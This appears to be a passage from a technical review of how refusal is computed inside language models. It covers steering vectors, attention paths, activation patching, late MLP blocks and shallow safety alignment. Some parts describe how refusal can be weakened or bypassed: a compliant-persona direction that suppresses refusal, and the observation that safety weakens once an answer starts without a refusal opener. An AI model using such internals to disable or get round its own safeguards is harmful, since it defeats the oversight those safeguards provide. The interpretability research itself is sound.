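The attention pattern changes only the multiplier on the steering value vector, and usually not by much, because a head's attention weights sum to 1 and the experimenter has added the same vector at every position. If a head splits its attention 90% to 10% between two tokens, it copies about the same amount of the steering value vector whichever token gets the 90%. Any difference comes from the factors $c_j$, which vary with the size of each state. If only one of the two tokens carried the added vector, the head would copy 90% of that amount when it attended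 mostly to that token and 10% when it attended mostly to the other.

Cheng and colleagues used the logit lens to decode the steering value vectors of important heads. The table shows some of the top 20 tokens.

| Model and vector | The added vector itself | One head's steering value vector |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, trained on refusal text | "disambiguazione", "httphttps" | "prohibition", "forbidding", "safety" |
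| Llama 3.2 3B, difference in means | "istan", "nowhere" | "forbidden", "prohibited", "cannot" |
| Qwen3 8B, difference in means | "illegal", "unethical" | "forbidden", "prohibited", "illegal" |

In Gemma and Llama, the heads turn a vector that does not decode to clear words into one that decodes to words about prohibition. The Gemma head in the table, head 1 of layer 16, gave words meaning "forbidden" for all three kinds of vector. Another Gemma head, in layer 17, worked against refusal, and its steering value vector decoded to harm-related words only after the researchers reversed its sign.

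The full lists are noisier than the selections. The list with "forbidding" also contains the programming term "DockStyle", and other heads' lists contain many unrelated word fragments. Cheng and colleagues do not report how often vectors unrelated to refusal would yield words like "forbidding". Most of the readable tokens name the theme of a refusal, so later blocks, mainly MLPs, still have to supply its opening words.

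### Blocking one path at a time

Cheng and colleagues then blocked different paths and checked whether the vector still changed full responses. To freeze the score path, they ran the model without the vector before each new token, saved all its attention weights, and reused them in the steered run. They froze the value path in the same way, which removed the effects of both the added vector and earlier steered blocks on the values.

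They also tested two direct effects of the vector. Subtracting it from the input to every head's value path removed only the steering value vectors. Subtracting it from the input to every MLP block did not remove the blocks' response to attention's output. The table shows how often the steered models still refused harmless prompts. The last column gives the loss of steering effect in percentage points, averaged over these experiments and those on harmful requests.

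| Blocked path | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 97% | 98% | – |
| Score path | 97% | 86% | 93% | 8.83 |
| Value path | 43% | 1% | 51% | 64.00 |
| Steering value vectors | 65% | 11% | 81% | 47.00 |
| Direct input to MLP blocks | 71% | 47% | 38% | 45.17 |

The frozen-score result is convincing because the experiment uses no gradients and freezes every head at once, so one attention score cannot make up for another. It is especially informative at the start of the answer, where the saved attention weights come from a model that is about to answer normally. Most steered responses still became refusals, so the added vector can produce a refusal without first redirecting attention.

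The test is weaker later in the response because both runs contain the refusal text written so far, and that text can affect the unsteered model's attention too.

The losses do not divide the total effect into separate shares, because the paths overlap. For example, a head may copy the vector through its value path into output that an MLP block then takes as input. The relative importance of the paths also differs between models. Llama hardly refused without the value path, while Qwen depended more on the direct input to its MLP blocks than on the steering value vectors.

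Cheng and colleagues emphasize that blocking the steering value vectors caused a larger loss than blocking the direct MLP input, but the averages are only two points apart, and practically equal on harmless prompts. They acknowledge that they did not examine the MLP blocks closely, even though at least half of the strongest connections lead to them.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) found a similar result for reasoning. They trained vectors that improve a model's mathematics when added to the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they added one such vector just before the last block, then sent it into only selected parts of that block. Skipping attention preserved more than half of the accuracy gain. Sending the vector into the values of a single head recovered the rest, while sending it into any one head's queries or keys had little effect.

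In Llama-3.1-8B, skipping attention kept about 70% of the gain, and no single head accounted for the rest. A vector added after the last block could only affect the output directly, since no later block processed it. In the Qwen model, this vector mainly made the response begin with "To", and adding that word to the prompt gave about three quarters of the same gain.

### A refusal feature that changes attention

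In *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic found a case where refusal depends on the score path. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance, while the base model still answered every question correctly.

Their analysis builds on *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which breaks an attention score into contributions from pairs of features, one on the query side and one on the key side. In ordinary multiple-choice questions, some heads have a query feature for needing an answer, which matches a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of the right option, so the heads attend to that option and carry its letter forward.

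With the harmful statement present, the "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in about 93% of cases, but the heads no longer reliably attended to it. Goel and colleagues traced the change to a query-side feature they call "refuse and redirect", which is active when the model detects harm and offers an alternative.

This feature interacted with harm-detection features on the key side, but not noticeably with the "correct answer" feature. It lowered the attention score wherever harm-detection features were present. In one answer-selecting head, this interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for random feature pairs. Weakening the refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%. Strengthening the harm-detection features on the wrong option made the model avoid that option instead and choose the right one 81% of the time.

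Goel and colleagues present these findings as preliminary. The findings support a causal role for the query side, but the 48.1% accuracy suggests that the mechanism mostly removes the heads' preference for the right answer instead of consistently selecting the wrong one.

### Task or method

The task explains part of the difference from Cheng and colleagues' result. In a multiple-choice task, the model copies the answer letter from the prompt, so its output depends on which option the attention heads attend to. The opening words of a refusal usually aren't in the prompt to be copied.

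The method also matters, because adding the same vector everywhere removes one way for it to affect attention. If we ignore normalization and set $\alpha$ to 1, the score between positions $i$ and $j$ is proportional to

$$x_iW_{QK}x_j^\top + sW_{QK}x_j^\top + x_iW_{QK}s^\top + sW_{QK}s^\top,$$

where $W_{QK}$ is the matrix for the head's score path. The last two terms are the same for every $j$. As Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, point out, the softmax ignores a constant added to all the scores in a row. The vector's presence in the keys therefore has no direct effect on attention. Only the second term can matter, and only if the vector on the query side matches some tokens' keys better than others'.

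Goel and colleagues found an interaction of this kind, between a refusal feature on the query side and harm features on particular tokens. A harmless prompt has few such tokens for the added vector to act on. On harmful requests, where the intervention weakened refusal, freezing the score path reduced the intervention's effect by 11.3 percentage points on average, compared with 6.3 on harmless ones. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small for tests of 100 prompts each.

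Luo and colleagues show that intervening on the score path can have a large effect on behaviour. They made models more truthful by adding vectors directly to the queries, which influence the output only through attention scores. Most of the improvement disappeared when they removed the vector components that changed some tokens' scores relative to others.

Natural refusals are a better test of whether the task alone explains the disagreement. In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) compared requests that differ in one word, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a model. They measured how much more each head attended from the last prompt token to that word when it was harmful. The heads with the largest increases were mainly in the early and middle layers. Later heads and MLP neurons wrote output aligned with a refusal direction.

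Strengthening the output of the selected heads and neurons increased the rate of safe responses to adversarial requests from 43.2% to 69.7%, averaged over six models, which shows that their output can affect refusal. The intervention did not separately test the shift in attention, because it changed the strength of the heads' output and not which tokens they attended to.

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) describes a similar order in two of the models that Cheng and colleagues studied. In Qwen3-8B, a head in layer 17 attends to the sensitive word in politically sensitive prompts, but to punctuation in matched harmless ones. Swapping activations between these prompts suggests that the head helps start the refusal. The later heads that strengthen the signal attend mostly to formatting and position tokens. In Gemma-2-2B, the corresponding early head is in layer 13.

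Cheng and colleagues added their vector after these heads, at layer 20 in Qwen and layer 15 in Gemma. In a natural refusal, attention may already have collected information from the harmful word by those layers. The added vector supplies the result of that step, so freezing attention in the later layers cannot show whether the earlier step needed attention.

Two of the later heads appear in both studies. One is head 4 of layer 22 in Qwen, which Frank found to strengthen the refusal signal and whose steering value vector decodes to "forbidden" and "prohibited". The other is head 2 of layer 15 in Gemma, whose steering value vector decodes to "seriously" and "NEVER" when the steering vector is the one trained on refusal text. With so few heads listed, the matches could be coincidental, but they suggest that the added vector acts through some of the same late components as natural refusals.

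The most plausible explanation is that the score path matters when the model gathers evidence of harm from particular tokens or chooses an answer from the prompt, and that the value path and MLP blocks are mainly responsible for turning an established refusal signal into words. Cheng and colleagues tested only one steering layer per model, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Adding the vector before the early attention heads might give a different result.

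An added vector may also differ from the natural signal in ways unrelated to the layer. Some steering experiments use vectors much larger than the differences they measured. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a study of how models track a changing state, multiplied its vector by eight before adding it. Cheng and colleagues kept the vector at its natural size, but they measured it at one template position and added it at every one, including positions where a natural refusal may carry little of it.

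The 2023 experiments on Llama-2-7b-chat show that adding a refusal direction at a single token position can be enough to cause a refusal. Later heads would then have to attend to that position to copy the signal, much as they would in a natural refusal. Repeating the frozen-attention test with a vector added at only one position would therefore help separate the effect of the task from that of the method.

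## What happens when late blocks are swapped or restored

Researchers replace a block's output while the model runs to test whether the model would still refuse if that block behaved differently. Attribution cannot show this because it divides up a score that the model has already produced. When Weng and colleagues replaced the outputs of some attention blocks in Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-12B, the models refused many more harmless requests. Holding a few later MLP blocks at their normal outputs undid nearly all of the increase. The same procedure had almost no effect on refusals in Qwen3.5-9B.

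### Copying activations between matched requests

The usual test is activation patching between two requests that differ as little as possible, such as how to make a bomb and how to make a pie. Copying from the harmful run into the harmless one tests whether the copied part is sufficient to cause a refusal. Copying the other way tests whether the refusal depends on it. The result is usually a share of the gap between the two runs:

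$$\text{effect}=\frac{s_{\text{patched}}-s_{\text{original}}}{s_{\text{donor}}-s_{\text{original}}}.$$

Here $s$ is the refusal score, and the researcher copies activations from the donor run into the original run. With the Gemma 2B scores of 18 for the original run and 25 for the donor run, copying an activation that raises the original score to 21.5 has an effect of 0.5.

The effect of swapping a block's output includes everything that later blocks do in response, so the shares of different blocks can add up to more than 100%. In the three-block example used for attribution, the late block supplies 6 points of the 7-point difference between the two requests. If it does so only in response to the middle block, swapping the late block's output removes 6 points (86%), and swapping the middle block's output removes all 7 (100%). The shares total 186% because both swaps count the late block's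 6 points.

### Llama-2-7b-chat and Gemma 2B

*Refusal mechanisms* was an early paper to apply this method to refusal, using requests that differed only in the object to be made. Copying the whole residual stream at one layer and position had a strong effect in two expected places. In early layers, it was strong at the object's token, where the copy in effect turned "pie" into "bomb". In late layers, it was strong at the last token, where the model computes its next word.

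A bracket in the chat template after the request unexpectedly carried a refusal signal in layers 5 to 15. Copying the outputs of six attention heads at that bracket made the model hedge about a pie recipe, and doubling those outputs made it refuse outright. In the comments, the experimenters added that the model still refused harmful requests without these heads' usual signal. The six heads were therefore sufficient but not necessary for refusal, which suggests that other mechanisms can also produce it.

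Tan found a similar shift between positions in Gemma 2B, which has 18 layers. Up to about layer 6, copying the residual stream from a harmful run into a harmless one worked only at the word that differed between the two prompts. Between layers 6 and 12, it worked at both that word and the last token. After layer 12, it worked only at the last token, where it restored the full difference in score.

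Some of this is unavoidable, because the last token's residual stream determines the next word, so copying it just before the output must also copy the score. The result is still informative because the shift is complete before the last six layers. Changing the harmful word's activations in those layers makes no difference, so everything they use from that word has already reached the last token.

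Tan then swapped whole groups of blocks. There were three ranges of layers, two kinds of block and two token positions, which gave 12 tests. A group counted as necessary if giving it the outputs from the harmless run moved the refusal score at least halfway to the harmless value. Four groups passed:

- MLP blocks in layers 0 to 6, at the word that differs
- attention blocks in layers 6 to 12, at the last token
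- MLP blocks in layers 6 to 12, at the last token
- MLP blocks in layers 12 to 18, at the last token

Each accounts for at least half of the difference, so they must be stages in a chain rather than separate contributions. Late attention did not pass at either position, although attribution had assigned large contributions to late attention blocks.

The evidence is weak, partly because Tan used only three pairs of instructions, about a bomb or a table, a gang or a business, and drugs or clothes. The halfway threshold is also arbitrary, since a group that moved the score by 45% would count as unnecessary. One group of middle-layer heads mattered for the three pairs but did not affect whether the model refused on a larger and more varied set of instructions. Tan judged the project "a largely negative result" and doubted that a crisp refusal circuit exists.

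### Why swapping single blocks did so little

Before grouping the blocks, Tan swapped them one at a time and saw hardly any change in the score, especially for attention. The simplest explanation is that many blocks each write a small part of the signal. Another is that the score levels off at high values of the refusal direction, so losing a little of it makes no visible difference.

In Tan's dose-response test, the refusal score rose roughly linearly with the amount of the refusal direction, up to 12. This is evidence against the score levelling off, so a block that supplies part of the signal should have a proportionate effect.

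Whether the model refuses depends on a threshold. Clear refusals began at about 6, and harmful instructions normally produce about 11, which leaves a margin of about 5 units. If a block that supplies one unit stopped doing so, the score would fall a little, but the answer might not change.

The threshold is approximate because Tan inferred it from a handful of answers, and one result doesn't fit it. When Tan restored 70% of the score gap by copying eight heads, the model refused only one of three harmless instructions, even though that score corresponds to an amount of almost 9 on the straight-line relation.

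Harmful and harmless instructions also gave different scores when Tan set the refusal direction to the same value in both, so something else must affect the score. It may be attention in layers 10 to 12, which could still bring information from the harmful word to the last token after the point where Tan fixed the direction. Tan guessed that it was self-repair.

Self-repair means that later blocks change their outputs to compensate for an intervention. It differs from redundancy, where several blocks carry the same signal and the model can do without some of them. Suppose three late MLP blocks each add 4 points to a refusal score, and the model refuses if the total is at least 6. If the first block stops contributing and the other two don't change, the score falls from 12 to 8, and the model still refuses because the blocks are redundant. If the other two self-repair by adding 5.5 each, the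 score falls only to 11.

As evidence for self-repair, Tan reports that the refusal direction tended to return in later layers after an intervention removed it, almost completely if the removal was at layer 5. But much of this return would happen without any repair, because the gap between harmful and harmless instructions builds up between layers 3 and 12, and at layer 5 the model has yet to write most of it. Showing self-repair would require evidence that later blocks write more of the direction after the intervention than they normally do.

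### Single swaps in larger models

Weng and colleagues swapped single blocks in 31 model configurations, 10 of which reasoned before answering. They copied the output of one attention or MLP block at the start of the answer from a harmful request to a matched harmless one, and vice versa. For each swap, they measured the change in the final refusal score and in how much the same layer's MLP block added to that score.

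Copying an MLP output from a harmful run into a harmless one generally raised both measures, especially in later layers. Copying an attention output also tended to raise the final score, most clearly from the middle layers on, but the MLP block in the same layer responded much less. Weng and colleagues conclude that attention's influence probably spreads over several later MLP blocks instead of passing to the next one.

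The agreement between the two MLP measures is partly built in, because the local measure is calculated from the very output that the swap replaces. In the last layer, no block follows and the state before the MLP block is unchanged, so the two changes are the same number:

$$\Delta\mathrm{RES}(x_L)=\Delta\mathrm{RWS}^{M}_{L-1}.$$

Agreement in earlier layers is stronger evidence because the blocks after them could have cancelled the change, as they did with the harm direction added to Sarvam-30B.

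### Restoring late MLP blocks

A second experiment tested whether the effect of attention passes through later MLP blocks. Weng and colleagues copied the attention outputs of several layers from a harmful run into a harmless one. They then repeated this while holding selected later MLP blocks at their outputs from the unmodified harmless run, so that these blocks could not respond to the change. If $S_{\text{clean}}$, $S_P$ and $S_{P+D}$ are the refusal scores in the unmodified, swapped and restored runs, the share that restoration undoes is

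$$\frac{S_P-S_{P+D}}{S_P-S_{\text{clean}}}.$$

The table gives this share for models answering without reasoning, along with the number of refusals among 100 harmless requests.

| Model | Share of the score change undone | Refusals, normal run | Refusals, attention swapped | Refusals, MLP blocks also restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 11 | 24 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 11 | 39 | 14 |
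| Gemma4-12B | 82% | 14 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 19% | 29 | 29 | 31 |

In the first three models, both the scores and the complete answers support a path from attention through late MLP blocks to refusal. In Qwen3.5-9B, the swap changed the score but produced no additional refusals, and most of the change in score remained after the restoration. That remaining change must have reached the output directly, through later attention, or through MLP blocks outside the selected set.

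The swap also had little effect when models reasoned before answering. Refusals rose from 7 to 9 in Qwen3-8B and from 8 to 9 in Gemma4-12B, and fell from 23 to 21 in Qwen3.5-9B. This is probably because each model had already written its reasoning about a harmless request, and the swap at the start of the answer left that text in place.

Restoring any late block might undo part of the change, so Weng and colleagues also restored attention at the same layers for comparison. They chose the layers using 50 pairs of requests, ran the test on another 50, and combined the results from both directions of copying.

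| Model | Restored layers | Undone by restoring MLP blocks | Undone by restoring attention blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22–23 | 26.5% | −15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20–23 | 79.4% | −34.6% |
| Gemma4-12B | 32–35 | 82.8% | 19.2% |

A negative figure means that restoring attention made the change in score larger. In the Llama and Qwen models, the net response of late attention must therefore have counteracted the swap, much as self-repair would, while the MLP blocks carried the change forward.

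Llama's figure for MLP blocks is far below the 64% in the first table. The earlier experiment restored five of Llama's layers and this one only two, so these percentages depend heavily on how many layers the researchers restore.

Randomly chosen blocks also undid a sizable part of the change. Weng and colleagues drew one random set of later MLP blocks per model, equal in number to the selected set. On harmless requests, the random sets undid 49% of the change in Llama-3.1-8B, 30% in Qwen3-8B and 74% in Gemma4-12B. The selected sets undid more in every model, but only by about nine percentage points in Gemma.

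Restoring four MLP blocks undid 74% of the change, although Gemma4-12B has at least 17 MLP blocks after the swapped attention layers. If each block passed on an equal and independent share, restoring four would undo less than a quarter. Some blocks may matter much more than others, or restoring one block's normal output may also prevent changes it would have caused in later layers. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that late MLP blocks as a group carry the effect than that any particular block does.

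### Weakening an opposing block in Sarvam-30B

Kompella and Mahajan scaled late blocks up or down instead of swapping them. In Sarvam-30B, attribution had suggested that the last layer's experts raise the refusal score and its attention block lowers it. The researchers tested this on harmful requests the model had wrongly answered, and used perplexity to measure the damage to fluency. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well.

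| Change to Sarvam-30B | Wrongly answered requests now refused | Perplexity relative to normal |
|---|---|---|
| Last attention block at half strength | 54% | 1.09 |
| Last attention block at quarter strength | 37% | 1.92 |
| Last layer's experts at double strength | 50% (of 6 requests) | 2.16 |
| Last layer's shared expert at triple strength | 0% | 23.7 |
| Edits to selected attention heads | 0–3% | 0.94–1.01 |

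Halving the attention block turned more than half of the wrong answers into refusals with little damage, and the model refused only one of 35 harmless requests. Doubling the experts made the text worse, and the six answers in that test were too degraded to count as clean refusals. Kompella and Mahajan's explanation is that amplification pushes the late activations outside their normal range, whereas weakening the opposing block releases a refusal that was already forming. Cutting the attention block to quarter strength produced fewer refusals and much worse text, so weakening it also works only within a narrow range.

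Editing individual heads did not change the refusal rate, which was already 3% without any edits. This test is weak because most replies hit the length limit before the model reached a verdict. Halving another late block, a useful control that is missing here, would show whether the effect is specific to the opposing block. Because Sarvam-30B reasons before it answers, some of the new refusals may come from changes in its reasoning rather than from a direct effect on the opening words.

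In Qwen3-30B-A3B, weakening the opposing attention block left perplexity unchanged. Amplifying the writing blocks raised the refusal rate by up to 24 percentage points, to 59%, but amplifying them by a factor of more than three made the output incoherent.

### The effect of the training method

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, found an attention head that opposes refusal in a model without experts. They trained three base models to refuse, each by three methods: training on example answers, training on examples with written reasoning added, and ORPO, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. They then swapped activations in the five most influential layers, using 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. A positive effect means that a component supports refusal, and a negative effect means that it opposes refusal.

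In all three versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one attention head in the second-to-last layer opposed refusal. Its effect was −0.33 after training on plain examples, −0.20 with reasoning and −0.15 with ORPO. The last MLP block in the reasoning version had an effect of +0.90. Qwen3-8B relied mainly on MLP blocks under every training method. In its ORPO version, the strongest head had an effect of +0.19, compared with +0.48 for an MLP block one layer later. MLP blocks can also oppose refusal, as one late block in Qwen's reasoning version did, with an effect of −0.36.

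In Gemma-2-9B, by contrast, every component the researchers tested supported refusal after training on plain examples or with ORPO, with effects between 0.24 and 0.47. They interpret this as redundancy. When adding a vector to one head barely changed the model's behaviour, they attributed it to the Hydra effect, McGrath and colleagues' 2023 name for self-repair.

A constant error in the measurement could also make every component look moderately important. The ranking of components in these two Gemma versions was unstable when the researchers resampled the prompts. In two supposedly identical runs of the ORPO version, 18 of the 256 harmless prompts changed from refusal to compliance. The opposing head in Llama is the more dependable finding because it had the same sign in three separately trained versions.

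### Persona and the late expression of refusal

Other signals can affect whether a late refusal signal becomes a refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, found that a direction representing a compliant persona weakens refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Adding the refusal direction at late layers partly restored refusal, but adding it earlier did not. They conclude that the persona affects how the model expresses refusal after computing the refusal signal.

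They also removed the persona direction at several depths, and refusal returned to almost its usual level only when they removed it within a narrow band of late layers. Part of that result follows from the design, because they had added the persona vector at a single late layer. Removing it at that layer undoes the addition, and removing it earlier cannot have an effect.

Removing the persona vector a few layers later is more informative. Refusal recovered less, which suggests that the blocks in between had already responded to the persona. The refusal-addition test is also better evidence for late gating, because an early refusal signal would pass through many layers before reaching the persona vector. However, Zhong and Li warn that early addition may cause a separate failure, and they do not identify the blocks responsible.

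### A compact circuit or a diffuse computation

Kompella and Mahajan call the late blocks in Sarvam-30B "a small, manipulable circuit", while Tan found many components working together in Gemma 2B. The difference depends largely on whether one counts directions, blocks or heads.

Refusal looks most compact when researchers count directions. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) compared seven categories of harm and found only seven features in Gemma-2-2B and ten in Llama-3.1-8B that were important for refusal in all of them. But many blocks can together produce one feature, so a small number of features doesn't imply that few components are involved.

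Studies that count components find larger sets that are partly shared. Kasliwal and colleagues selected the parameters that mattered for refusal in each of five categories of harm. The sets overlapped by 57% on average, which suggests a common core. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, describe refusal as "not diffusely encoded", although their sets contain 28% to 48% of the blocks before the layer they studied. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, the circuits for an added refusal vector contain about a tenth of the connections.

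Swapping a single head has a small effect. Frank narrowed the candidates with other tests, then swapped heads between 120 pairs of sensitive and ordinary prompts and measured how well the model predicted the start of its answer to the ordinary prompt. For each model, the table shows the effect of the head with the strongest evidence of starting the refusal, as a share of the gap between the two prompts.

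| Model | Head | Effect of replacing it on sensitive prompts | Effect of copying it into ordinary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | layer 17, head 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% |
| Phi-4-mini | layer 13, head 7 | 3.37% | 3.31% |
| Gemma-2-2B | layer 13, head 2 | 8.45% | 1.34% |

The effect in Qwen is tiny but well above what Frank found when randomly flipping the signs of the measurements. Switching off these heads also reduced the contributions of 10 of the 14 later heads tested across the three models. Direct attribution would have missed the Qwen head, which ranked 292nd of 1,152.

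An intervention that has a small effect on the score can still have a large effect on behaviour in particular cases. Phi-4-mini did not refuse any of 120 encoded requests. When Frank copied in the activation of head 7 from the plain version of each request, the model refused 58 of them, according to an automated check. The equivalent test in Qwen3-8B produced no refusals, even with ten heads, but that model refused few of the plain requests to begin with. Interventions on a single head or layer had no clear effect on refusal of ordinary harmful requests.

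*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports a similar pattern for false refusals of harmless requests. Swapping the output of a single attention head at the last token only occasionally changed whether the model refused, mostly when the head was in a late layer. The paper concludes that refusal depends on circuits spread over many layers.

Frank describes the organisation as "sparse without being pointlike", which fits the evidence better than either extreme. Most components have little effect, but dozens or more matter, and these can partly replace one another. Even in Sarvam-30B, the successful intervention changed a whole attention block, while edits to its most important heads had no measurable effect. "Small circuit" is a reasonable description of a few late blocks in that model, but nobody has shown that a few heads are enough.

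### Why studies disagree about late attention

Late attention was unnecessary in Gemma 2B, opposed refusal in Sarvam-30B, and carried much of the effect of an added refusal vector. These findings can all be correct because the experiments intervened on attention in different ways.

Swapping a block's output tests only how it differs between two requests. Suppose an attention block writes $c$ on a harmless request and $c+d$ on the matching harmful one. Then

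$$\text{change from swapping}=-d, \qquad \text{change from halving}=-\tfrac{1}{2}(c+d).$$

If the block opposes refusal equally on every request, $d$ is zero, so a swap has no effect, but halving the block removes half of its opposition. Tan's swaps and Kompella and Mahajan's scaling could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same block. Direct attribution on harmful requests alone also includes $c$. This may explain why the method assigned credit to late attention in Gemma 2B, though cancellation between blocks is another possible explanation.

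The location of the signal also matters. When Gemma 2B refuses naturally, the signal has reached the last token by layer 12, so later attention heads have little left to copy there. Adding a refusal vector at every position gives later heads a signal to copy wherever they attend. *What Drives Representation Steering?* reports that between 48% and 72% of the strongest connections start at attention heads, depending on the model.

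"Late" also covers a wide range of depths. Tan's late group is the final third of the network, and the opposing blocks and heads in Sarvam-30B and Llama-3.1-8B are in the last or second-to-last layer. In the 36-layer Qwen3-8B, Weng and colleagues restored attention in layers 20 to 23, not far past the middle. Training also matters, since the opposing head in Llama was more than twice as strong after training on plain examples as after ORPO.

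Findings still conflict for the same late layers of Qwen3-8B. Frank found heads in layers 22 and 23 that strengthen refusal, while Weng and colleagues found that attention in layers 20 to 23 counteracts an induced refusal. Frank tested selected heads on politically sensitive prompts, whereas Weng and colleagues restored whole attention blocks on harmful requests. The strengthening heads may be a minority within blocks that mostly counteract refusal, or the two kinds of request may use different heads. Repeating the head-by-head test in these layers with harmful requests would distinguish the two explanations.

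## Why training concentrates refusal in the first few tokens

Safety training changes a model's predictions most at the first few tokens of its response. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) documented this pattern in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* and called it shallow safety alignment. The most likely reason is that a base model can already continue a refusal, so training mainly has to make it start one.

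### Divergence by token position

Qi and colleagues compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. They gave both versions the same harmful request $x$ and the same first $k-1$ tokens of an answer, $y_{<k}$, then compared their predictions for the next token using the KL divergence:

$$D_k=\sum_v p_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{p_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}.$$

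The divergence is zero if the two models give every token $v$ the same probability. Suppose the chat model gives "I" a probability of 95% and the base model gives it 5%. If we treat all other tokens as a single token, the divergence is 2.65. If the base model gives "I" 90% instead, the divergence is about 0.02.

Qi and colleagues measured this divergence along harmful answers to 330 requests. In both model families, it was much higher at the first few tokens than later. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*, found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B, where the divergence fell from about 1.8 at early positions to about 0.5 at late ones.

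The text in Qi and colleagues' test is a harmful answer, so the low values at later positions mean that the chat model continues such an answer much as the base model would. They also found that safety is weaker once an answer has begun without a refusal, which fits this result. The curve doesn't show how much the two models differ in the middle of a refusal.

### Starting a base model's answer with a refusal

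On the same 330 requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma chat model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on 50 other harmful requests. Every refusal began with "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill".

Qi and colleagues tested how much of a chat model's safety a base model would gain if they supplied only the opening words of a refusal. The base model wrote the rest of the answer, and GPT-4 judged whether the result was harmful.

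| Supplied opener | Harmful answers, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful answers, Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Without a supplied opener, the chat models gave harmful answers 0% and 2.1% of the time. The longest opener made the base models about as safe on these requests. An apology alone worked less well, probably because harmful instructions fit more naturally after an apology than after "but I cannot."

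The judge looked for harmful content, so an answer that rambled or broke off would also have counted as safe. The test therefore shows only that a base model rarely gives harmful help after a refusal opener, not that it writes a good refusal. That is still enough for a developer to make harmful answers rare by changing only the first few predictions, and the divergence curve suggests that ordinary safety training takes roughly this shortcut.

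### Examples and rewards that favour the opening

Qi and colleagues trace the shortcut to the training data and rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. People who write refusals normally refuse at once, so the examples almost never show an answer that starts helping with a harmful request and then stops. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model is rewarded for answers it writes itself. Once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it writes too few harmful beginnings for training to correct what follows them.

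Gu and colleagues add that RLHF and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, both discourage large departures from the original model. Changing only a few tokens keeps the departure small. The same opening also gets a good reward for almost any harmful request, so the model doesn't have to learn a different one for each topic.

Early concentration may not be specific to safety. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by a different group (Qi, Qiu and colleagues), found that in general preference data, the signal separating preferred responses from rejected ones is often concentrated in the early tokens.

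The data explanation has some experimental support. When Qi, Panda and colleagues trained a model on examples that begin with harmful text and then turn into refusals, its divergence from the base model increased at later positions. Training can therefore change the model's predictions for later tokens when the examples contain something new for it to learn there.

### Why later refusal tokens teach the model little

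Training has little effect deep inside a harmful answer because examples are missing there. It also has little effect deep inside a refusal, even though the example refusals can be hundreds of tokens long. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weak effect inside refusals to autoregressive consistency, the tendency of next-token prediction to extend whatever kind of response has already begun.

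They assume that after some position $t_c$ in a training answer, the base model gives each next token a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is small. Two propositions follow:

- Where the base model is nearly certain of the next token, a small change to its parameters hardly changes its predictions.
- When supervised fine-tuning or DPO starts from that base model, most of the gradient therefore comes from the early tokens.

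A theorem extends the result from the first training step to a fixed number of steps if the learning rate is small enough. Each update barely changes the predictions for later tokens, so they remain nearly certain and again produce little gradient at the next update.

The cross-entropy loss used in supervised fine-tuning gives a simple illustration. The loss on one token is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct token. Its derivative with respect to that token's logit $z$ is

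$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z}=-(1-p),$$

so training pushes the logit up with a strength of $1-p$. In an invented example, the base model gives the refusal opener a probability of 0.02 and a later word in the refusal a probability of 0.9. The push is 0.98 on the opener and 0.10 on the later word. Suppose each training step raises the correct token's logit by exactly this amount and leaves the other logits alone.

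| Training steps | Probability of the opener | Probability of the later word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 90% |
| 1 | 5% | 91% |
| 3 | 25% | 92% |
| 5 | 56% | 93% |

After five steps, the model is more likely than not to start refusing, while its prediction for the later word has barely moved.

The example leaves out the length of a refusal. A hundred later tokens with a push of 0.10 each have a combined push of 10, about ten times that of the opener. But those pushes favour many different words depending on the context, while the opener is nearly the same in every example, so its pushes reinforce one another. The uniformity that Gu and colleagues measured probably matters as much as the predictability of the later words.

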